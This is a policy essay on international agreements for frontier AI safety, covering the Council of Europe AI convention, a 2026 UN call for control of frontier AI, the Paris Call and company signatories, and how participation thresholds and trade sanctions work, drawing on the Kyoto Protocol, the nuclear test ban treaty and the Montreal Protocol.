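The convention also contains a concession of the kind illustrated by the ten-state example. The United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies. Under the compromise, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies in full or take "other appropriate measures", a phrase that leaves it a great deal of freedom. Negotiators made the treaty shallower partly to keep the United States involved, but so far the United States has only signed it and will not be bound by it until it ratifies.

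The option still lets willing members restore some of the depth. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the full obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen the looser measures. But the EU said it will do this by implementing its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. By Downs and his co-authors' standard, the EU's ratification, the only one so far, has almost no depth because the EU has promised to do what its law already required.

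### The Call for Control

In September 2026, leaders at the UN General Assembly in New York issued a text that directly addressed frontier AI. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version, a day later, had 21 countries. The list includes Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

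The leaders made the most demanding proposals in any of the declarations. They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes set levels of capability.

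The proposals were ambitious, but the leaders mostly addressed them to others. Companies were to develop the safety protocols, and UN members were to explore the proposed institution. No signatory promised to pass a testing law by a certain date or to pay for the new institution. The commitment was shallow because a government could sign without changing anything it did.

Besides the United States and China, the large countries that had not signed included France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions against treating a missing signature as opposition, and at least two cases support that reading. France launched its own declaration seven weeks later and cited the September text as groundwork. Stanciuc notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week as the Call that he wanted to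 broker a global AI agreement through his country's coming presidency of the G20. Some governments may prefer to sign a text they have written themselves.

### The Paris Call

Fewer governments signed the French declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the news agency dpa (2026), in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, there were six signatories, and the leaders of eight countries took part in the meeting. Those eight countries and France are the nine on the Dutch list. That list may therefore include participants that did not sign, so six is the safer number.

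The declaration's wording differs slightly between official versions. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification. A treaty has one authentic text that settles such differences, but a declaration can do without one because no court will have to apply it.

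The signatories made three main commitments. They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. They will share information about serious incidents and other early signs of harm. Policy makers also promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

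On paper, the Paris Call binds its signatories more than the September text did, because in it they state what they themselves will do. Five of the six governments that signed it had also signed in September. The other 15 of the 20 September signatories, including Germany, Spain and Australia, had not signed the Paris Call by the time of the Canadian list.

That seems to trade breadth for depth, although the comparison is imperfect. The Paris Call came out of a single meeting of about 50 people, which most of those 15 governments' leaders did not attend, and it remains open to new signatories. France can still attract wide support on easier subjects. A day later, at the Paris Peace Forum, it launched a declaration on AI and children that dozens of countries signed, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

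In some respects the Paris Call is also weaker than the September text. It replaces mandatory testing with support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices". Instead of proposing an international institution, it proposes exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Companies signed the Paris Call but not the September text, and the softer wording on testing may well have been necessary to get them to sign.

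### Can a company sign in place of its government?

Ten companies signed the Paris Call, according to the Canadian list. Four are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The others are Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom). If six governments signed, eight of the ten companies signed a text that their own government did not. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

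The developers among them promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This second promise is the most specific in the document, and it covers the stage before release, when outsiders have the most difficulty seeing a company's strongest models.

The attraction for the six governments is that OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three leading companies in the field. In the earlier example, full compliance by ten middle powers cut the number of unreviewed training runs worldwide by 2%. If companies responsible for 50 of the 100 runs instead signed a declaration and submitted half of those runs to outside review, the number of unreviewed runs would fall by 25%, provided no work moved to other companies. Partial compliance by companies that conduct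 many of the runs can therefore reduce the number of unreviewed runs more than full compliance by states that account for few.

A company's signature is also a poor substitute for a state's because it covers only one developer, while a state that ratifies a treaty can bind every developer on its territory, including future ones. The free-rider problem arises among companies too, since a company that signs is exposed to rivals that did not. If safety work delays its model by two months, Google or a Chinese developer can use that time to win customers.

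At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

Anthropic, which signed in Seoul and again in Paris, had separately made a stricter promise not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A developer that takes safety seriously enough to sign may therefore still withdraw if enough rivals stay outside, and it can do so without a parliament's approval or a notice period.

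A company's home government can also press it to loosen its restrictions. In the same month, the American Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on certain military uses of its models, and when the company refused, declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The dispute showed that a government can penalize a company for keeping limits it dislikes, though no international declaration was involved.

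One of the Paris Call's commitments depends on the United States, which stayed outside it. The signatories promise strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the most relevant national authorities are American. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. GCSP reports that the framework is voluntary and that the order rejects compulsory licensing. American companies have therefore promised strict compliance with national standards, but their government has chosen not to make the standards for testing before release compulsory. Some American states go further. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and a New York law sets a deadline of about 72 hours for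 such reports.

The White House seems comfortable with company promises in themselves. In September 2026, after a meeting there, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". The White House's attitude makes it easier for American companies to sign something like the Paris Call without offending their government, as long as the terms stay voluntary. It also limits how much those terms can require.

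Company signatures are probably most useful for things a company can do alone and without much sacrifice, such as disclosing test results, reporting incidents and building a shutdown mechanism. They are least reliable for restraint that would make a company fall behind its rivals. A company needs some assurance that its rivals will hold back too, and governments can enforce that in a way that a group of companies can't.

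### Starting small, or settling for little

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA considers the Paris Call too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk and no deadlines. A year earlier, CeSIA had helped launch a campaign for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviors that they would prohibit everywhere. In its press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts would not be enough to manage a technology that crosses borders. The Paris Call appeared seven weeks before the campaign's deadline and sets no red lines, so it is a disappointment by that standard.

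The signatories of the Paris Call present it as a foundation. They say they want immediate, tangible results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and intend to build on existing frameworks. GCSP's opinion piece makes the general case for this approach, arguing that states almost never begin by negotiating a complete system of rules for a new technology. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states started with narrow, practical steps and institutions grew from them.

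For AI, the piece suggests testing before deployment, a common definition of a serious incident with a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, and a shared threshold of computing power for deciding which models to scrutinize. It adds that Chinese practice is already moving this way. Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents, and a leading Shanghai laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. If Chinese practice is moving this way, common technical standards could eventually connect members and outsiders, even if China never signs a Western declaration.

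The historical examples provide little evidence about whether six governments can start an agreement that Washington and Beijing will later join. The United States hosted the 1944 conference that created the modern system of aviation rules, and it proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union joined at the start. Those institutions started small and grew, but the most important countries were already members.

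Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make a better argument for starting small in a second article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). If the states that want deep cooperation form a group first and admit others later, on the group's terms, cooperation can end up deeper than if everyone joins at the start. Reluctant states that join at the start would help write the rules and weaken them to a level they would accept. On this view, the absence of the United States and China helps by leaving willing governments free to set demanding rules before the reluctant ones join.

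The Paris Call has the small membership that this strategy requires, but not the strong commitments. Only six governments signed it, far fewer than supported the September text, yet its terms on testing are still soft. The six could strengthen it on their own, for example by requiring independent tests of any frontier model sold in their countries. Their promise of a public repository of evaluation results is easier to check and needs neither American nor Chinese consent, but they set no date for it.

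## Minimum participation thresholds: protection for members, or a veto for those who stay out

The six governments behind the Paris Call could adopt strict rules, but they would bear the burden alone if nobody followed. Many treaties reduce that risk with a minimum participation threshold, a rule that the treaty binds nobody until a set number, share or list of states has ratified it. A threshold lets a government commit before it knows what others will do. It can also let one reluctant government delay the treaty for all the others.

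### How a threshold changes a state's choice

In the coalition model, an agreement among five identical states collapses because a member gets 8 if it stays and 12 if it leaves while the other four continue to cooperate. Suppose the treaty now needs five ratifications to enter into force. A state's best choice then depends on how many others ratify.

If three or fewer others ratify, the treaty has no effect whatever the state does, so the state loses nothing by ratifying. If exactly four others ratify, the state gets 8 by ratifying and 0 by refusing, because its refusal stops the treaty. If five others ratify, the treaty takes effect either way, and the state gets 20 as an outsider but only 12.5 as the sixth member.

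A threshold makes early ratification safe and stops a pivotal state from free riding, but it attracts no states beyond the minimum. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) notes that governments often fail to act together because they are unsure whether others will cooperate. With a threshold, a government that ratifies in the mistaken belief that others will follow loses little, because the agreement does not bind it until enough states have joined.

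Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why states that would like to free ride agree to a minimum participation threshold at all. In their model, states first set the threshold, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they choose their policies. Solving it means starting from the last stage and working back.

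In an example with six identical states and the same payoffs as before, each member of a coalition of *m* states cuts *m* − 1 units in the last stage. In the middle stage, exactly as many states join as the threshold requires, for the reasons just given. The states can therefore foresee the result of any threshold they might choose at the start.

| Threshold | Total cut | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Average payoff |
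|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 12.5 | none outside | 12.5 |

A state that does not know whether it will end up inside or outside goes by the average and chooses a threshold of six. A state that is confident of staying outside prefers five, which gives it 20. It still wants a threshold, because without one only three states would cooperate and it would get 6. This fits Carraro and colleagues' conclusion that countries can all agree on a threshold even when some do not intend to sign. A leading state might therefore support a high threshold for a treaty it does not plan to join, provided the others can reach it on their own.

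Large states may be well placed to stay outside an agreement and still benefit from it. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011), a survey of the field, reports that all countries tend to join in models where they are identical, but that when countries differ, those with enough bargaining power can remain free riders. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) likewise finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that countries may settle on a different rule.

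#### Two ways the protection can fail

A threshold relies on the threat that the willing states will do nothing if too few join, but they may not carry it out. Suppose the threshold is six and one state refuses. The other five could write a new treaty with a threshold of five and get 8 each instead of 0. If the sixth state expects them to do so, it expects 20 from refusing and only 12.5 from joining, so it refuses. If it expects them to form only the ordinary coalition of three, it expects just 6 from refusing, so it joins. A leading state's decision may therefore depend on what it thinks the middle powers would do without it.

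The protection also usually ends when the treaty enters into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless the text provides otherwise. A member of the five-state treaty could ratify to bring it into force and leave later, which would give it 12 while the other four stayed bound. Negotiators can close this gap with a continuing threshold, like that of the Genocide Convention, which would cease to be in force if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties.

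### Setting the level when some states will never join

A threshold of 100% prevents free riding, but the agreement cannot take effect if even one state refuses. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, examined this trade-off for countries that know their own interests but must guess at others'. If an agreement can leave every country better off, a threshold of 100% is best. If some countries gain so much from the harmful activity that they will never join, the best threshold is the lowest one at which the willing countries still ratify.

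An example built on Kohnz's assumptions shows why the word "still" matters. Ten countries each emit one unit of pollution, and each unit causes every country a harm of 1. A willing country gains 2.5 from its own emissions. An unwilling one gains more than 10, so it would prefer that everyone pollute than that nobody does. Each country has a 70% chance of being willing, and all decide at the same time.

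| Threshold | Chance that enough countries are willing | Does a willing country ratify? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | no |
| 7 | 65% | yes |
| 8 | 38% | yes |
| 10 | 3% | yes |

At a threshold of six, a willing country has a 17% chance of being pivotal. In that case its ratification prevents six units of harm at a cost of 2.5, a net gain of 3.5. But there is a 73% chance that six others ratify anyway, and then it loses 1.5 by joining. The expected loss outweighs the expected gain, so it stays out, and so does every other willing country. At seven, the chance of being pivotal rises to 27%, the net gain rises to 4.5, and ratifying becomes worthwhile. Seven is therefore the best choice, although the treaty still fails about a third of the time.

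If the United States and China have made clear that they will stay out of an AI treaty, a threshold that requires their participation guarantees that the treaty will fail. But a very low threshold is also a mistake if it lets each middle power assume that the others will uphold the treaty without its help.

### What happened in laboratory experiments

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested thresholds on 72 people in twelve fixed groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, every player could keep a unit worth 10 or contribute it to a common account. Each contribution paid about 4.5 to all six players, including the contributor. A player who contributed alone would end the round with about 4.5 instead of 10, but if all six contributed, each would end with about 27.

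Players voted on how many of them had to join before an agreement took effect, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. They then chose whether to join while watching the others decide, so they could see when the agreement depended on them. Only those who joined contributed, and only if the group reached the threshold.

Every contribution produced a return in half the groups, but only the first three did in the other half. In those groups, the most efficient agreement therefore had three contributors and three free riders. Under that agreement, the contributors ended with 13.5 and the free riders with 23.5.

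| Result over 120 rounds | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the efficient threshold | 86 rounds | 59 rounds |
| That agreement then took effect | 82 of the 86 | 28 of the 59 |
| An agreement of any size took effect | 102 rounds | 57 rounds |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Thresholds worked very well when they required every player to join. By comparison, players earned between 22% and 60.5% of the maximum in three similar experiments without a threshold. In an earlier experiment, McEvoy (2008) also found that contributions rose when an agreement needed every player to join. But they fell when members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement, which suggests that a threshold can bring states in without making them comply.

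The failures in the groups that needed only three contributors are more relevant to a treaty without the leading states. In 31 rounds, a group chose a threshold of three and then failed to reach it. In 18 of those rounds, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. Where payoffs were equal, the blocker gave up 3.5 rather than let three others earn 10 more than the contributors. Some groups avoided the problem by requiring all six to join, even though this made half of the contributions worthless.

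McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Governments may feel the same about a treaty that limits them but not American and Chinese companies. They could then reject an agreement that would benefit them, just because the outsiders would gain more. However, twelve groups are a small sample, and a cabinet has more time to decide than the players, who had 60 seconds.

### Counting states

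The simplest threshold is a number of ratifications. Its main advantage when leading powers stay away is that no single state can block it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons needed 50 ratifications, and Honduras supplied the 50th in October 2020. No nuclear-armed power had signed by then (The Vibes, *Treaty banning nuclear weapons to enter into force*, 2020). The agreement on marine life in the high seas needed 60 and entered into force on 17 January 2026 (Karsu, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026).

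A participation threshold can be so low that meeting it shows almost nothing about support for the treaty. According to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025), the treaty creating that body took effect once China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention also sets its threshold by number of ratifications. It needs five, at least three of them from Council members (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union is not a member, so its ratification did not count toward the three. Three small European countries could meet that condition, and neither the United States nor China can prevent them. But the convention could also enter into force without covering any leading developer.

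A participation threshold based on the number of countries treats Bahrain and the United States alike. This causes few problems for a treaty on sharing test results, which can be useful even with a handful of members, but it poorly suits a treaty whose benefits depend on which countries take part.

### Measuring the share of the problem: Kyoto

Negotiators can instead require that members account for a set share of the problem before a treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, needed 55 ratifications, including from industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

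The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions. The other countries could have reached 64% without it, so it had no veto on its own. Russia had no veto either before the United States withdrew in 2001, since the other countries held 83%.

After the American withdrawal, the remaining countries had a combined share of 64%, only 9 percentage points above the 55% threshold. Any country or group with a share larger than 9% could now stop the treaty from taking effect by staying out. Russia had 17%, and without it the total could reach only 47%. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* called Russian ratification "vital" after the American decision.

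Japan had about 8.5%, so it could block the treaty with the help of almost any other industrial country. When Australia also refused, taking away another 2 points, Japan could block it alone.

#### What the pivotal countries obtained

The parties made some of the concessions in the treaty's own rules. In the months after the American withdrawal, they settled how much carbon absorbed by managed forests each country could count toward its target. Japan obtained an allowance of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year and Canada 12 million. Russia's allowance was initially 17.6 million, but Russia held out until the other parties raised it to 33 million. Each allowance reduced the cuts the country had to make elsewhere.

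Russia also bargained over matters unrelated to climate. The European Union hinted at visa-free travel for Russians and support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol*. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that European countries made significant concessions in trade talks to win ratification, and quoted a senior Western official who saw "horse-trading". Russia joined the WTO in 2012, but Russians never got visa-free travel to the EU.

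Ratifying required very little of Russia. Its target was to emit no more than in 1990, and its emissions had already fallen far below that level as Soviet industry collapsed. fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* noted that Russia could benefit considerably from carbon credits, which it could sell to countries above their targets. The American withdrawal gave Russia a veto, but it also cost Russia some of this income by removing the largest likely buyer.

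Russia's ratification reached the United Nations on 18 November 2004. Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004) reproduced the UN announcement that the protocol would bind 128 parties ninety days later. The treaty survived the loss of its largest emitter, but its members accepted weaker terms to save it. The threshold was also a poor measure of what the treaty would achieve, because it gave Russia credit for 17% of past emissions although Russian membership required almost no new cuts.

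*Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (Barrett 2002) argues that Kyoto's participation threshold was too low to give countries a good reason to take part. A threshold above 64% would have made US ratification necessary for the treaty to enter into force. That might have put more pressure on Washington, but President Bush objected to the treaty's cost and its lack of limits on developing countries, and a higher threshold would have changed neither. More likely, Kyoto would never have entered into force.

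### Naming the states: the nuclear test ban

The strictest threshold requires every state on a named list to ratify. This can work when the list is short and every state on it wants the treaty. The 1946 whaling convention needed six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it entered into force within two years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force 180 days after 44 listed states have all ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to ensure that every state able to build a bomb, including India, Pakistan and Israel, was bound not to test one. India objected strongly to the pressure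 this rule put on it to join, and has never signed.

Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. According to a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but only 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified it. Of the other nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. No listed state has ratified since Indonesia did in February 2012, so Russia's revocation left the treaty further from entry into force. In its July 2026 report, the treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026), still described entry into force as a central priority.

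A treaty that takes effect only after every state on a long list ratifies it can fail even when nearly all of them are willing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44. If each had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.98^44, or about 41%. In practice the chances are not independent, and that makes things worse when rivals are on the list, because each can use the other's absence as an excuse. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Moscow cited the American failure to ratify as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification. Neither country faced a legal penalty, because the treaty was not binding on them.

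The members did not give up on the treaty, however. None of the other 35 listed states has followed Russia. A preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions, although on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In 2021, the UN Secretary-General said the treaty had created "an almost universally adopted norm" against testing (Global Issues, *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty*, 2021). From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test.

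It is hard to say how much of that restraint the treaty caused. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had stopped testing before it opened for signature, and China stopped in the summer of 1996. All five had tested enough to keep their weapons working without more explosions. Still, the case shows that governments can do the work they are willing to do under a treaty even while a threshold keeps it from taking legal force. An AI treaty that could never enter into force might still support a shared testing laboratory or an incident-reporting office.

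| Threshold | Example | Who can block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Nuclear weapons ban: 50 | no single state | in force, no nuclear-armed members |
| Share of the problem | Kyoto: 55 states and 55% of emissions | large states, especially after another has refused | in force after concessions |
| Named states | Nuclear test ban: 44 | every state on the list | not in force after 30 years |

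### What an AI treaty could reach without the leading states

Under one proposed treaty, middle powers would use economic and other pressure to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. This threshold is meant to keep the first members from paying heavy costs, or provoking a superpower, while the group is still too small to have influence.

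The highest threshold the rest of the world could reach is 100% minus the shares of the absent states. By International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, the United States produces about 26% of world GDP at market exchange rates and China about 17%. The United Nations estimates their shares of world population at 4% and 17%, and Epoch AI puts their shares of computing power at 72% and 10%.

| Measure | Without the United States | Without China | Without both |
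|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 74% | 83% | 57% |
| Population | 96% | 83% | 79% |
| AI computing power | 28% | 90% | 18% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every other country joins. Even so, with both leading states outside, the treaty could exceed a 20% threshold for GDP and population by 37 points of GDP and 59 points of population. No single country has a share that large, so none would have the veto that Russia had over Kyoto.

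The margin is smaller if we count only the countries that might really join. The six governments that signed the Paris Call represent about 7% of world GDP and less than 2% of world population. Adding the three other countries on the Dutch government's list brings the totals to about 14% and 4%.

The population rule is harder to meet than the GDP rule. The European Union has about 18% of world GDP but only 5.5% of the population. With India, which has nearly 18% of the population, it would pass both tests, at roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of population. Without India, even a group made up of the EU, Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would have only about 19% of the population.

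India could therefore ask for a lot in return for ratifying, much as Russia could in 2004. It has not signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI or the Paris Call, so it would probably set conditions for its support. In a group of just the EU and India, every large European country would also be pivotal, because the group would have less than 2 percentage points of GDP to spare and Germany alone has about 4%.

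#### What each measure would secure

GDP is a rough measure of the economic pressure a group can apply. A group with 20% of the world economy is a large market that American and Chinese companies would not want to lose. But its combined economy would be smaller than that of the United States, and GDP does not show whether its members control anything that AI developers need. The Netherlands has only about 1% of world GDP, but chip production depends heavily on its machines. A threshold could instead name the main suppliers, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. That would secure more leverage with fewer members, but each supplier would gain a veto, and a leading state could keep the treaty from taking effect by pressuring one of them.

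A population threshold gives an agreement a claim to represent many of the people advanced AI would affect. It would also keep the agreement from becoming a club of rich countries, but neither advantage directly restrains a developer.

Computing power is the measure most closely tied to the danger, since developers need a great deal of it to train and run frontier models. It is also the measure on which the absence of the leading states matters most. All the middle powers together could not reach a threshold of 20% of computing power, even though that is well below Kyoto's 55%. The United States could meet it alone. If only the United States stayed out, the remaining countries would exceed the threshold by 8 percentage points, so China, with 10%, would have a veto. As with Kyoto, one leading state's refusal would give the next largest state the bargaining power.

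The share of computing power that other countries could reach without the United States is also falling, because the United States is receiving more of the new supply than its share of the total. The Kyoto negotiators avoided this difficulty by fixing 1990 as the base year. For AI, a fixed base year would be out of date within a couple of years, and members could then meet the threshold with chips that no longer mattered much.

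Some obligations, such as burdensome limits meant to prevent loss of control over AI, may make sense only if both the United States and China take part. A threshold based on computing power would have to be above 90% to require both, because countries other than China could reach 90% without it. But any group of countries with 10% could then block the treaty too. It would be simpler to name the two states as required parties. This would protect members from making a pointless sacrifice, but it would give a veto to two governments that have left the nuclear test ban treaty unratified for three decades.

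Negotiators can set different thresholds for different parts of a treaty. Incident reporting and shared testing could begin after five or ten ratifications, while limits on members' own development could wait until the leading states had joined. The middle powers would have a working agreement in the meantime, and neither the United States nor China could block it by staying out. But the treaty would place no legal limit on the most dangerous projects until both had ratified.

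## Using trade and technology to bring outsiders in

A participation threshold protects members from bearing a treaty's burdens alone, but it gives a leading state that is content to stay outside no reason to join. Members can create a reason by reserving something the outsider wants, such as components or access to their markets, for states that join. Governments did this successfully to protect the ozone layer. Several proposals would do the same for AI, though outsiders may control more of what members need than members control of what outsiders need.

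### Why a trade ban needs many members

In a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett found that threatening to ban trade with outsiders can bring every country into an agreement that free riding would otherwise undermine, but only if enough countries have already joined.

The coalition model can show why. Suppose there are ten identical states with the same payoffs as before, trade between any two is worth 4 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. If *j* other states are members, a state that joins gets *j*²/2 from the agreement and 4*j* from trade. If it stays out, it gets *j*(*j* − 1) from the members' cuts and 4(9 − *j*) from trade with the other outsiders.

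| Other states already inside | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 50 |
| 9 | 76.5 | 72 |

If only two states are members, a state that joins keeps two trading partners and loses seven. With six members, it does equally well whether it joins or stays out, and with seven or more it gains by joining. The last state outside would lose trade worth 36 by staying out and gain only 31.5 by free riding.

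The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one where no state joins and one where all ten do. A participation threshold of seven can move states from the first to the second, because the trade ban then starts only once most states have joined. If all ten join, members never have to use the ban against anyone.

A large outsider can reverse this result. Suppose nine states have joined and the tenth is a leading state, so that trade with it is worth 12 to each member instead of 4. A member gets 64 if it stays. If it leaves, it loses its trade with the other eight but regains its trade with the leading state, and gets 68. It would get only 60 if the outsider were an ordinary state. The coalition therefore starts to break up even though nine of the ten states belong to it. Whether a trade ban works depends less on the number of members than on how much they trade with each other and with the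 outsider.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought in China and India

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, which was very hard to achieve without the United States. It entered into force in January 1989.

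From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties. In 1993 the ban expanded to cover exports and products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's limits. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until the rest had little choice but to join too.

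The parties also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical, because customs officers could not reliably tell from a finished product whether its maker had used CFCs.

China and India stayed out at first. They had more than a third of the world's people and used few CFCs, but both expected to produce many more refrigerators. Using CFCs to make them could have undone much of what the members achieved. The two countries argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. The treaty already gave developing countries a ten-year delay, but this did not satisfy them.

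In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London and created a fund to cover the extra costs developing countries faced in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They promised it $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Every country has since joined, and the members have eliminated nearly all use of the chemicals the treaty originally covered.

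*An International Climate Success Story*, from the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that advocates carbon pricing, credits both the trade ban and the financial and technical help. Their effects on China and India are hard to separate because the money arrived just as the ban was tightening. Taiwan is better evidence for the ban. It could not join because most governments do not recognize it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway to protect its exports.

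The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence about how an agreement works without the leading states. The United States was a member from the start and had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, according to the OECD. The members also made most of the world's CFCs, so they gave up little when they stopped buying from outsiders.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would each keep a minimum domestic price on carbon emissions, for example through a tax. They would also charge a single tariff rate on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on carbon content because it is simpler and covers far more of an outsider's exports.

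He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the regions did little more than they would have done with no agreement. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, low tariffs were enough for full or nearly full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to keep every region in the club.

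The cost of restraint explains much of this pattern. If costs behave as in the coalition model, doubling a club's carbon price roughly quadruples a state's cost of joining, so the penalty for staying out must also rise about fourfold. Moderate trade penalties can support moderate commitments but quickly become too weak as commitments deepen.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against his tariffs. He acknowledged that the tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and proposed changing the law to allow them. A large outsider might retaliate even if the law allowed them. In 2012 the European Union suspended a charge on the emissions of intercontinental flights after the United States, China and others resisted it.

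Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the ten-state example, if one state refuses to join, each of the nine members loses 4 from the ban and gains nothing unless the outsider gives in. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate. He recommends addressing climate change through several linked agreements on individual gases and sectors.

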